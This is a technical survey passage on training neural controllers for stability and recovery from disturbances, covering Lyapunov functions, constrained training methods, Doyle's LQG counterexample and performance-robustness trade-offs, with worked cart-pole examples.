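# Training neural controllers for stability and recovery: methods, costs and evidence

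## Feedback, disturbances and stability

A neural controller is an artificial neural network that reads the state of a physical system, such as a robot, a chemical reactor or a power grid, and computes the next control input, such as a motor torque, a valve setting or a generator's output. Engineers who design a controller by hand derive a formula from a model of the system. To train a neural controller, they instead adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores well on some measure. That measure usually describes normal operation, so a network can score very well even if the system doesn't recover after a shove, a gust of wind or a faulty reading.

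Control theory has studied this property since Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. Methods for training stable neural controllers apply his ideas to machine learning. Some add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, while others restrict the network so that only stable behaviour is possible. A pole balanced on a cart is enough to explain the definitions behind these methods.

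The pole stands on a hinge, and the controller pushes the cart left or right along a track to keep the pole upright. The state x consists of four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole and its rate of turning), and the control input u is the force on the cart. From one instant to the next,

x_next = f(x, u, w), with u = π(x).

f is the physics, π is the network and w is the disturbance, meaning anything that moves the system off its expected course. Substituting the second formula into the first gives x_next = f(x, π(x), w). This equation describes the closed loop, in which the cart, pole and network act on each other as one dynamical system. Stability is a property of the closed loop, not of the network alone, because the same network may balance one pole and drop another.

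The two usual ways to train π are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network controls the system by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and receives a reward at each step (for example, one point for every step the pole stays up). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the action that an expert, either a person or an existing controller, took in each recorded state. For both methods, nominal performance is the reward, cost or imitation accuracy under the conditions assumed in training, without unusual disturbances.

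### Stability and Lyapunov functions

For simplicity, let x be only the tilt of the pole, and suppose the tilt grows by a fifth at each step without control: x_next = 1.2x + u + w. The controller u = −0.7x changes this to x_next = 0.5x + w, so the tilt halves at each step when there is no disturbance.

The target, x = 0, is stable if small errors stay small, meaning that for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that a run starting within δ of the target always stays within ε of it. A hanging pendulum without friction is stable in this sense, although it never stops swinging. Asymptotic stability also requires runs that start nearby to converge to the target. Exponential stability also sets a minimum rate of convergence, |xₜ| ≤ C·ρᵗ·|x₀| for some constant C and some ρ below 1. The halving loop satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

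For a network with thousands of weights nobody can write down the trajectories and inspect them. A Lyapunov function makes that unnecessary. It is a function V of the state with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else in some region, and V(x_next) − V(x) < 0 for every x in the region except the target. Energy is the model for it. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, starts from a pendulum with friction, whose energy falls whenever it moves. (At the turning points the speed is zero and the energy stands still for an instant, so the strict condition fails there and the proof needs an extra theorem.)

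Since V never rises, a run that starts in the set where V ≤ c stays there, and for small c that set lies close around the target, so the target is stable. The conditions also force a return to the target. Suppose a run did not converge. V would level off at some positive value, and the run would stay in the shell where V lies between that value and V(x₀). If the shell is bounded and the closed loop and V are continuous, each step there lowers V by at least some Δ > 0. After more than V(x₀)/Δ steps V would be negative, which is impossible, so the run must converge. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) use the same argument to bound the arrival time. If every step outside a target set either enters the set or lowers V by at least Δ, the system arrives within V(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up.

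V = x² is a Lyapunov function for the halving loop x_next = 0.5x, because V(x_next) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x². V therefore falls by 75% at each step. A decrease by a fixed fraction of V proves exponential stability if V lies between two positive multiples of |x|².

Most closed loops return to their target only from some starting states, and the set of these states is called the region of attraction. Tedrake gives the example of a continuous-time system whose state x changes at the rate −x + x³. With V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1, and the region of attraction is the interval −1 < x < 1. In discrete time, even if V decreases on the step from every point of a box, a single step may leave the box and land where V is not guaranteed to decrease. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) therefore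 works with the part of a box where V lies below a threshold, and requires that no step from this part leave it.

### Four kinds of disturbance

A single push, such as a knock against the pole, moves the state once. The closed loop then runs undisturbed from the new state, and it recovers if and only if that state lies in the region of attraction.

A sustained force, such as a steady wind or a sloping track, can shift the point where the system comes to rest. In the halving loop, a constant w leaves the tilt at 2w instead of zero. A sustained force can also shrink the region of attraction. Adding a constant 0.25 to the rate in Tedrake's example moves the resting point from 0 to about 0.27, and the edge of the region on that side moves in from 1 to about 0.84.

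Sensor noise affects the system only through the controller, which computes the action u = π(x + n) from a reading of the state x with error n. The more strongly the network responds to tilt, the more its responses to this error shake the system.

Model error means that f itself differs from the f of training. This can destroy stability, sometimes when the error is in an unexpected direction. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tests cart-pole controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next control update. A conventional Lyapunov-based controller failed when the true mass was 0.7 times the assumed mass, because the lighter system moved faster than its model predicted. A learned controller with a safety filter stayed stable by shortening its update intervals by 37%. Varying the mass by up to 40% during training removed the sensitivity with negligible loss of nominal performance. Methods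 designed for robustness can also suffer from model error. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark suite that separates changes in the dynamics from external disturbances, found that one such method, OMPO, lost much of its performance when gravity and wind, or the lengths of a simulated robot's torso and foot, varied.

Input-to-state stability covers disturbances that do not stop. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, defines it by a bound, here with w as the input:

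|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far).

The first term grows with the starting error and fades to zero with time. The second grows with the disturbance and is zero when there is none. For the halving loop, the bound is |xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 2·max|w|. The matching Lyapunov condition allows V to rise only while the state is small relative to the disturbance.

Dashkovskiy (2025) points out in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that a linear system that is asymptotically stable without input is automatically input-to-state stable, but a nonlinear one may not be. Sontag gives the example of a system whose state x changes at the rate −arctan x + w, where w is the input. Without input, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the arctan term never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57) in magnitude, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. This matters for controllers because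 every real motor has a maximum force.

### Three measures of recovery

"It recovers well" can mean that the system returns quickly, that it survives a large displacement, or that little error remains while a disturbance persists. Three controllers for the one-number pole rank in a different order on each of these measures. The noise in the last column is random and independent from step to step, with standard deviation σ.

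| Controller | Closed loop | Steps from tilt 0.5 to below 0.01 | Largest tilt survived | Resting tilt under a constant force of 0.01 | Spread of tilt under sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic: u = −1.2x + x³ | x_next = x³ | 2 | just under 1 | 0.01 | about 1.2σ |
| Gentle: u = −0.3x | x_next = 0.9x | 38 | no limit | 0.1 | 0.69σ |
| Stiff: u = −1.2x | x_next = 0 | 1 | no limit | 0.01 | 1.2σ |

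A controller can recover quickly from a small tilt and still fail from a large one. The cubic controller brings the pole back in two steps from a tilt of 0.5, but from 1.1 it sends the pole to 1.33, then 2.36, then 13. A network that fits its data closely near upright and extrapolates badly would behave much like this. The gentle controller recovers from any tilt, but it takes 38 steps from 0.5, and under a constant force it leans ten times as far as the cubic one. Fast correction can also increase the remaining error when the sensor is noisy. The stiff controller corrects the full measured tilt in one step, including any sensor error, and ends up with nearly twice the jitter of the gentle one.

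The stiff controller looks best of the three on most counts, but it becomes unstable if the motor delivers twice the commanded force. Its closed loop is then x_next = −1.2x, so the pole swings wider with each step, while the gentle controller settles faster than before. "No limit" also assumes that the motor can supply any force required. With forces capped at 1, no controller can recover from a tilt of 5, because the pole gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 per step and the motor can remove at most 1.

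For robots, too, what counts as recovery depends on the measure. *ADP* (2026) compares humanoid walking policies by success rate, recovery time and velocity error after pushes from four directions. In one test, a sideways push changed the robot's speed by 3.0 m/s. Under a policy that matched the visible form of reference motions, the robot regained its posture but may still have been rotating with little damping. A score based on posture alone would not have shown any such rotation.

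### Why high average reward does not imply recovery

Suppose that one training episode in a thousand contains a hard push, and that the network drops the pole every time. Its average reward is at most 0.1% below that of a network that always recovers, so training barely favors the network that recovers.

A controller's performance in normal operation is a poor guide to how well it recovers from disturbances. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) compares two controllers in a simulation of muscle-driven walking. Both walked stably before a backward push. The controller built from optimised reflexes failed after about 4.5 seconds in every push test, at both 75 N and 100 N. The controller that added reinforcement learning to the reflexes recovered from single pushes of both sizes and from 75 N pushes every five seconds, but fell after 20.1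 seconds when the repeated pushes were 100 N.

Adding pushes to the training helps, but results inside the trained range may not hold outside it. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies with pushes of up to 150 N and tested them with pushes of up to 300 N. The policy with the highest success rate inside the trained range did not have the highest rate beyond it.

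The problem is worse in imitation learning, because an expert who balances well seldom lets the pole lean far, so the recordings contain few large tilts. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how errors then compound. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that the expert rarely visited, where the network is less accurate and makes a larger mistake. The standard remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, and trains again on the enlarged data. Without these extra answers from the expert, imitation can fail badly even when the expert and the system are both stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that there are tasks in which both the system and the expert's closed loop are exponentially stable, but the error of smooth, simply randomised imitators grows exponentially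 with the length of the run, relative to the error achievable on the expert's own states. The theorem concerns the worst cases in a class of tasks and leaves open how common they are.

The reward can also fail to penalize divergence that comes late. For example, if a closed loop multiplies a pole's tilt by 1.01 at each step, and episodes last 500 steps unless the tilt passes 0.2 radians, a pole that starts at 0.001 radians reaches 0.145 by the end of the episode. It earns a perfect score, although it would have passed the limit at step 533.

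Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. If the penalty at each step is the square of the tilt, and the tilt grows by a factor g per step, the discounted total stays finite as long as γg² < 1. At γ = 0.99, the total is finite even if the tilt grows by 0.5% a step forever. With heavier discounting, even the optimal controller may let the pole fall. Suppose the penalty at each step in the one-number model is x² + 10u². The optimal controller multiplies the tilt by 0.77 at each step when γ = 0.9, but by 1.06 when γ = 0.5, because later penalties are then discounted so heavily that preventing the fall doesn't justify the control effort.

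The relation between γ and stability need not even run in one direction. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a two-dimensional linear system that the optimal controller destabilises for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stabilises on either side of that range. They also recall that a γ close enough to 1 always gives stability in problems of this type. Since practice favours values near 0.99, instability of the exact optimum is probably the lesser worry. Trained networks, however, fall short of the optimum, and the Lyapunov condition shows why that matters. Let V(x) be the discounted total cost from x onwards under the controller, and ℓ(x) the cost of the current step. Then V(x) = ℓ(x) + γV(x_next), and rearranging gives

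V(x_next) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x)] / γ.

Without discounting, the right side is −ℓ(x), and the total cost is a Lyapunov function. With discounting, this holds only where the step cost ℓ(x) exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar condition to show that even an optimal policy needs a large enough γ, and to bound how far from optimal a policy can be before the stability proof fails. A worse policy has a larger V, which makes the condition harder to meet. According to *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024), discounted methods in discrete time typically guarantee only practical stability, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood of the target.

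### Early attempts to join learning and stability theory

Around 2000, two American groups tried to give reinforcement learning the guarantees of control theory. One was at the University of Massachusetts, where Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto combined reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000). Perkins and Barto developed the idea further in 2002. Their main example was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Their Lyapunov function was the energy the pendulum still needed to reach the upright position. They designed two control laws by hand, each of which reduced this missing energy by at least a fixed amount in every decision period, and the learner chose between them. The pendulum therefore reached the top even if the learner chose at random.

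In simulation, the constrained learner, which had the guarantee, succeeded in all of its first ten test trials, compared with 50.4% for a learner without the guarantee. Another learner could use the two safe laws but didn't have to. It succeeded in 96% of its first ten trials and ran out of time in the rest. After 20,000 training trials, the constrained learner took 21.0 seconds to bring the pendulum upright, while the unconstrained one took 18.7. The constrained learner always had to push in the direction of motion, whereas the others learned to add energy faster by braking hard at the end of a swing and reversing quickly.

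*Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues at Colorado State University, 2001) builds on robust control, which designs for a whole set of possible systems at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability* (Anderson, Young and colleagues) describes the procedure, in which a network runs in parallel with a conventional controller. For the stability proof only, the engineer replaces the network's nonlinear units and changing weights with uncertainties of bounded size. The proof yields a box around the current weights within which the closed loop is stable, even while the weights change. Learning continues until the weights reach the edge of the box, and then the program computes a new box.

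On a simulated distillation column whose behaviour differed from the model, the ordinary controller had a squared error of 0.646, the robust controller 0.286, and the robust controller with learning 0.243. Learning without the boxes eventually performed just as well, but went through periods of instability first. An engineer had to supply a linear model with bounded errors for the column and an energy function for the pendulum, and Perkins and Barto conceded that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find for a given problem.

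## How a stability requirement enters training and why it can cost performance

One early project got its guarantees by restricting which control laws the learner could choose, and the other by restricting the learner's weights. Some later methods still use such restrictions, while others let the network violate the requirement but penalize violations during training. A stability requirement can enter training as a weighted penalty, a constraint with a learned multiplier, a projection, or a family of controllers that is stable by construction.

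The one-number pole is enough to compare them. Its tilt follows x_next = 1.2x + u + w, where w is now random and independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance one. Each step costs x² + 10u². With u = −kx, the closed loop is x_next = ax + w, where a = 1.2 − k. The variance of the tilt settles at the value that equals a² times itself plus 1, which is 1/(1 − a²), so the average cost per step is

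J = (1 + 10k²) / (1 − a²).

J is smallest at a ≈ 0.71, where it is 6.86 and the effect of a push takes 9 steps to fall to 5% of its original size. Suppose this is too slow and the specification requires a ≤ 0.5. Without noise, the Lyapunov function V = x² must then fall at least as fast as in the halving loop. The controller that meets this requirement with the lowest J has a = 0.5. It recovers in 5 steps, but J rises to 7.87, which is 15% higher. Requiring a ≤ 0.3 cuts recovery to 3 steps and raises J to 10.0.

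### A weighted penalty

The simplest method adds a term to the training loss that is zero when the controller meets the requirement and grows with the violation. Here the loss becomes J + λ·max(0, a − 0.5), where the engineer picks the weight λ before training. With λ = 4, training settles near a = 0.635 and misses the requirement, because lowering a further would raise J faster than it lowers the penalty. At a = 0.5, J rises by about 8.2 per unit decrease in a, so any λ above 8.2 holds the controller exactly at the limit. Squaring the violation makes training smoother, but the penalty's slope then falls to zero at the limit, so no weight meets the requirement exactly. A weight of 100 gives a ≈ 0.536, and 1,000 gives 0.504.

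Another common form adds the constrained quantity itself, giving J + c·a, and so still penalises a after the controller meets the requirement. With c = 10, the controller settles at a ≈ 0.43 and a cost of 8.53, although it could have met the requirement at a cost of 7.87. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this form for non-negotiable requirements, partly because a non-convex problem may have no weight that gives the right answer. In their example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, gives the point where sin x = ε. But the minimum of cos x + c·sin x lies at π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the constraint, and at 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies it more strictly than necessary.

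Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties on violations. With ε = 0.5, the loss cos x + λ·max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its minimum at the correct point for every λ above about 1.73. But π/2 remains a local minimum no matter how large λ is, so gradient descent that starts close enough to it will end there.

### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Instead of guessing the weight, an algorithm can adjust it while the controller trains. The engineer states the limit, and after each round the algorithm sets

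λ ← max(0, λ + η(a − 0.5)),

where η is a step size. The weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the controller violates the limit and falls when there is slack. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 10, and minimising J + λ(a − 0.5) fully in each round, a goes from 0.71 to 0.68, 0.64, 0.60 and 0.57, and reaches 0.504 after ten updates. Meanwhile λ approaches 8.2, the threshold that the fixed penalty needed. This number is also the price of the requirement, since tightening the limit from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the cost by about 0.08.

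Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the saving on a different problem, training a network in which at least half the weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed coefficient by bisection took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) describes the multiplier as a memory of past violations, which a fixed coefficient lacks.

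The update of λ is a feedback loop and can be unstable. In the pole example, λ overshoots if η is above about 26 and never settles if η is above about 52. A Lyapunov condition must hold at every state, but a single multiplier on the average violation can settle while a few rare states still violate the condition badly. Some methods therefore train a second network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks make the multipliers oscillate more, and an existing remedy often sacrifices task performance. The paper's method computes a target value for each multiplier and fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression.

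In *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) keep one multiplier but apply it to the average of the worst quarter of the violations in each training batch. They take V from a linear model fitted to recorded data, and their algorithm raises the multiplier until predicted increases in V are nearly gone. They prove stability for the fitted model and state that extending the proof to the real system would need a separate analysis of the model's error. Their experiments required only that V not rise, which keeps the state near the target but does not by itself prove that the state returns to it.

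### Projection and stability by construction

Projection replaces a controller or an action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. When applied to the controller, it follows each training update. In the pole example, the update pulls k towards 0.49, and the projection moves it back to 0.7, the smallest value for which a ≤ 0.5. Training ends at a cost of 7.87, and k is in the permitted set after every projection.

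When the projection acts on the action, the network proposes a force u and a filter replaces it with the nearest force for which |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.5|x|. At a tilt of 1, for example, the filter changes −0.49 to −0.7. The closed loop then has a = 0.5, but the network may still have k = 0.49, so without the filter recovery again takes 9 steps. There may also be no permitted force, as happens at tilts above about 1.43 if the motor's force cannot exceed 1. For realistic systems, the projection usually requires solving an optimisation problem at every update or every action, which adds computing time.

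A family of controllers that is stable by construction needs no correction during training. For example, if k = 1.2 − 0.5·tanh θ, then θ can be trained without any constraint, because tanh θ always lies strictly between −1 and 1 and the factor a = 0.5·tanh θ therefore meets the requirement for every θ. The optimum is at the edge of this family, so θ grows without limit as the cost approaches 7.87. Many systems also have complete families, which contain every stabilising controller of a given kind. The formula for k assumes that the growth factor is 1.2 and that the motor delivers exactly the commanded force. If either assumption is wrong, the real pole differs from the one the guarantee covers.

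The four forms therefore differ mainly in when their guarantees begin and in what they rest on.

| Form | During training | After training | Away from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | No guarantee | Compliance if the weight is large enough and training finds the minimum | No guarantee without a separate proof |
| Learned multiplier | No guarantee; violations raise the weight | Compliance within a tolerance, usually on average over the training states, if training converges | No guarantee without a separate proof |
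| Projection of the controller | Compliance after every update | Compliance | Holds wherever the constraint implies stability, if the model is right |
| Projection of the action | Compliance at every step that has a permitted action | The same, as long as the filter stays on | Holds under the same conditions, if the model is right |
| Stable by construction | Compliance for every parameter value | Compliance | Holds for every state that the assumptions cover |

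The penalty looks better in the scalar example than it would for a network, because one number, a, describes the scalar closed loop at every state. Training a network evaluates the penalty only at sampled states, so it may be zero at all of them while the condition fails in between. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that multipliers have the same limitation, since a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data. A verifier can close this gap after training by checking the condition over a whole region.

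### Pushes and model errors can call for different controllers

Suppose the motor delivers b times the commanded force. The closed loop becomes x_next = (1.2 − bk)x + w, which is stable only if b is between 0.2/k and 2.2/k. A controller that returns faster has a larger k, which lowers both limits. The table below also gives the cost per step under a steady push of size 1 without noise. For these controllers, no other disturbance of the same average power causes a higher cost.

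| Factor a | Gain k | Average cost under noise | Steps to 5% | Cost under a steady push | Stable for b between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (no requirement) | 0.49 | 6.86 | 9 | 40.7 | 0.41 and 4.5 |
| 0.635 (penalty, λ = 4) | 0.565 | 7.02 | 7 | 31.5 | 0.35 and 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.87 | 5 | 23.6 | 0.29 and 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 3 | 18.6 | 0.22 and 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 15.4 | 1 | 15.4 | 0.17 and 1.8 |

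Controllers further down the table resist pushes better but tolerate less excess force from the motor. Because they are stiffer, they can also work with weaker motors. The upper limit on motor strength is always eleven times the lower one, so a faster return lowers both limits by the same factor. The safest row therefore depends on whether the real motor is more likely to be stronger or weaker than modeled.

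The trade-off also gets worse further down the table. Going from the first row to the third raises the cost under noise by 15% and lowers the cost under a steady push by 42%. Going from the fourth row to the fifth raises the cost under noise by 54% and lowers the cost under a steady push by only 17%.

### Doyle's example: optimal controllers without margins

In the pole example, the controller reads the whole state, but many real controllers must infer part of it from a noisy sensor. If the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the optimal controller is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from the model with each new reading, and then applies a linear control law to the estimate. When the whole state is known, no filter is needed, and the optimal controller is a linear-quadratic regulator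 (LQR). In continuous time, an LQR has a guaranteed stability margin. With a single input, the loop stays stable if the actuator delivers half the commanded force or any larger multiple of it.

It was still unclear whether the LQG controller had any such guarantee until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed, with a counterexample, that it has none. The counterexample has two state variables. The first changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ and the second at the rate x₂ + u, and the same random disturbance, of intensity σ, acts on both. The sensor reads only x₁, with noise. The cost function is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies both state estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the error in its prediction of the sensor reading.

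Now let the actuator deliver m times the commanded force while the filter still assumes m = 1. The stability of the closed loop depends on a polynomial whose coefficients must all be positive, and its constant term is 1 + (1 − m)df. Stability therefore requires

m < 1 + 1/(df).

For q = σ = 1, the limit is about 1.06, so 6% too much force destabilises the loop even though the controller is optimal for its model. Since d and f grow without bound as σ and q grow, the margin can be arbitrarily small. The note *doyle counterexample* gives numerical values. With q = 1 and σ = 10¹², the loop tolerates only about 2 parts in 10 million of excess force. An LQR with q = 1 tolerates any excess, and it also tolerates a drop in force to 0.47 of the nominal value.

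The fragility comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each command using the assumed force. When the real force differs, the estimate of the unmeasured variable is wrong, and the controller multiplies that error by a large gain. In this example, a larger σ (more assumed disturbance) or a relatively lower penalty on control effort makes the design more fragile, although engineers had often treated both as ways to make a design less sensitive.

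Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the fragility comes from the objective rather than the method used to optimize it. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) trained a four-parameter linear controller on a discrete-time version of Doyle's system. They ran gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points and calculated the expected reward exactly, so sampling error did not affect the results. The best controller had a cost-function value about 8% above the optimum and became unstable if the actuator gain rose by 1.1%, compared with 0.07% for the exact optimum.

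Adding random pushes during training didn't solve this. In Doyle's example, the margins shrank as the variance of the pushes grew. Multiplying the control input during training by a random factor, uniformly distributed between 1 − b and 1 + b, did help. As Venkataraman and Seiler raised b from 0 to 0.4, both the margin and the cost rose. The same pattern appeared in a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft. Ordinary training runs for the aircraft reached nearly equal costs, between 0.0075 and 0.0085 against an optimum of 0.0072, but the size of gain change the resulting controllers tolerated ranged from about 1.3% to 31%. Neither example used a neural network, but training one on the same reward with the same limited sensor would create the same incentive.

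### Random and worst-case disturbances together

Doyle's example proves that an optimal controller can lack robustness, but it doesn't show how much performance one must give up to obtain it. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculate this in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* for linear systems whose full state the controller can observe. In their model, both random noise and an adversary disturb the system. The adversary knows the state and the noise so far, and chooses the most damaging disturbance with average power at most ε. With ε = 0, the problem reduces to LQR. Without the noise, it becomes H-infinity control, whose controllers are designed only for the worst case and tend to perform poorly under ordinary noise.

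The first step in solving the mixed problem is to replace the limit on the adversary's power with a penalty. The adversary then maximises the controller's cost minus γ² times the power it uses. When γ is very large, the adversary does almost nothing and the solution approaches the LQR. As γ falls, the controller becomes more conservative, until at a critical value γ∞ no controller can keep the adversary's gain finite. For each γ above γ∞, a single matrix equation gives both the best controller and the worst disturbance. A search over γ then finds the value that matches a given ε.

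This method produces the controllers in the table above when applied to the pole. Setting γ ≈ 5.3 gives a = 0.5, γ ≈ 4.4 gives a = 0.3, and a goes to 0 as γ falls to γ∞ ≈ 3.9. The controller at a = 0 is the stiff one, which tolerates less excess force than any other in the table. A controller designed for the worst possible push can therefore still be fragile against an error in the motor's strength.

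The paper then compares the nominal cost NC(K) of any stabilising control law u = Kx with that of the LQR, K*. The exact difference, known from earlier work, is

NC(K) − NC(K*) = Tr[Σ(K)(K − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀP*B)(K − K*)].

Here Σ(K) is the covariance of the state under K, B describes how the input acts on the state, R is the weight on control effort, P* is the matrix that gives the LQR's future cost from each state, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the scalar example the formula becomes (k − 0.488)² × 16.86/(1 − a²). For k = 0.7 this is 1.01, which is the difference between 7.87 and 6.86. Because the deviation from the optimum is squared, a small deviation adds very little cost. This is why the penalty with λ = 4 cut recovery from nine steps to seven while raising the cost by 2.4%.

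Lee and colleagues bound this difference from above and below for a given γ, when γ is large enough. Both bounds shrink as γ⁻⁴ and grow with the variance of the noise. The upper bound is also larger when the system is hard to control in some direction, where even a strong input barely moves the state. The lower bound is larger when disturbances easily move the system under the LQR. The upper bound has large constants, so it is more useful for comparing systems than for predicting the size of the difference.

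Their numerical trade-off curves agree with the bounds. In the system they used, the input drives the second state variable, which drives the first with strength ρ. They varied ρ from 0.3 to 1.2. For each ρ, they designed controllers for values of ε from 0 to 0.1 and plotted the cost under noise alone against the cost with an adversary at ε = 0.1. When ρ was small, the first variable was hard to control, and the curve moved up and widened, so robustness sacrificed more nominal performance.

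In a second test, they simulated the longitudinal flight of a linearised Boeing 747. The LQR did best under pure noise, but the mixed design was close behind. When the noise had a slowly varying mean, such as a changing wind might cause, the mixed design did better than the LQR, the H-infinity controller and an older compromise between the two. As expected, it also did best against the adversary, which was the disturbance it was designed for.

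A follow-up by Lee, Zhang and colleagues, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), extends the method to controllers with partial, noisy measurements, as in Doyle's example. In its experiments, poor controllability and poor observability (sensors that give little information about some part of the state) compounded each other and made the trade-off more severe. The analytical bounds still cover only control with a fully measured state and state estimation, each on its own.

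### Three sources of cost

In the scalar example, the requirement causes all of the performance loss, because no controller with a ≤ 0.5 has a cost below 7.87. Better training cannot remove this kind of loss, so an engineer can only relax the requirement. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) has a parameter for this purpose, the rate at which V must decrease. Reducing this rate limits the control effort but slows convergence.

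A certificate that is too simple is a second source of performance loss, because it rejects controllers that meet the stability requirement. Take the closed loop x₁_next = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂_next = 0.5x₂. Every run converges to zero. But from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 the next state is (2, 0.5), and the function V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4.25. A training term based on this V would penalise a stable controller and push it towards a different one, which would probably perform worse. Using V = x₁² + 8x₂², which falls at every step, avoids this loss. Many physical systems also move away from their target before returning to it. For example, when someone knocks a balanced pole, its tilt first grows, even under a good controller.

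Kushwaha and Biron attribute part of the performance loss in their tests to such a certificate. They compared their constrained learner with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on, over five training runs per task. When simulated quadrotors had to follow a moving path, the constrained versions earned 4–15% less reward. Kushwaha and Biron argue that V, a fixed quadratic function of the tracking error, doesn't account for the path's movement and so cannot fully fit a task in which the error must sometimes grow. They also mention error in the fitted model. Because they left a time-varying V to future work, the experiments don't separate the two causes. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. For example, on two-dimensional tracking, SAC scored 195.6 ± 11 and the constrained learner 180.5 ± 14.

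The third source of lost performance is harder optimisation. Training may fail to find a good controller even when one exists that satisfies both the requirement and the certificate. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller and V together, penalising any Lyapunov condition that is not met by a margin ε. A larger ε makes the closed loop settle faster but the optimisation harder, so the choice of ε also depends on what the solver can handle.

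In an early version of LC-SAC's three-dimensional quadrotor task, the average violation was 868 and the multiplier could reach 50, so the penalty could reach 43,400, while the task reward was about 5 to 10. The learner scored 34 on tracking. After Kushwaha and Biron rescaled the fitted model and corrected V to be zero at the target, the learner scored between 125 and 136.

In the other case, Kushwaha and Biron removed the constraint and added w·(V(x) − γV(x_next)) to the reward at each step, where γ is again the discount factor. The learner then lost 77% of its reward on two-dimensional tracking and over 90% on both three-dimensional tasks. In the discounted sum of the added terms, each V(x_next) term cancels the V(x) term of the following step, so over a long run only w·V(x₀) remains if V stays bounded. The controller cannot change its starting state, so the best controller is the same as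 before, and nearly all of the loss must come from the optimisation. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that a constraint with a multiplier is necessary on quadrotors, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because they did not test an ordinary fixed penalty on violations.

### When the cost is zero

A stability requirement does not reduce performance if the best unconstrained controller already meets it, the certificate can verify this, and training still finds that controller. In the pole example, the requirement a ≤ 0.8 does not reduce performance because the optimum has a ≈ 0.71. The multiplier then stays at zero, and a penalty on violations has no effect near the optimum. In imitation learning, a cap on the network's Lipschitz constant also need not reduce performance, in principle, if the expert's control law stays under the cap.

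For many problems, requiring stability alone does not reduce performance. Without discounting, J grows without limit as a approaches 1, so the optimum is stable without any added requirement. The loss comes from requiring more than stability, such as a faster return or a wider margin. With discounting, however, the optimum can itself be unstable, and any stable controller then scores worse on the discounted measure.

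A stability requirement can even improve measured performance when ordinary training or design falls short of the true optimum. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* includes a nonlinear example in which an LQR, which is optimal only for a linear approximation, brought the system to its target from 4 of 12 starting states. The controller learned together with a Lyapunov function succeeded from all 12 in each of five training runs. On Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole task, plain SAC scored 105.8 ± 52 because training sometimes collapsed, with scores as low as 1.7. A version that constrained the average violation of the stability condition scored 131.7 ± 1. The version that constrained the worst quarter of violations still collapsed in one of five runs and averaged 110.2.

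## Lyapunov decrease as a penalty in the training loss

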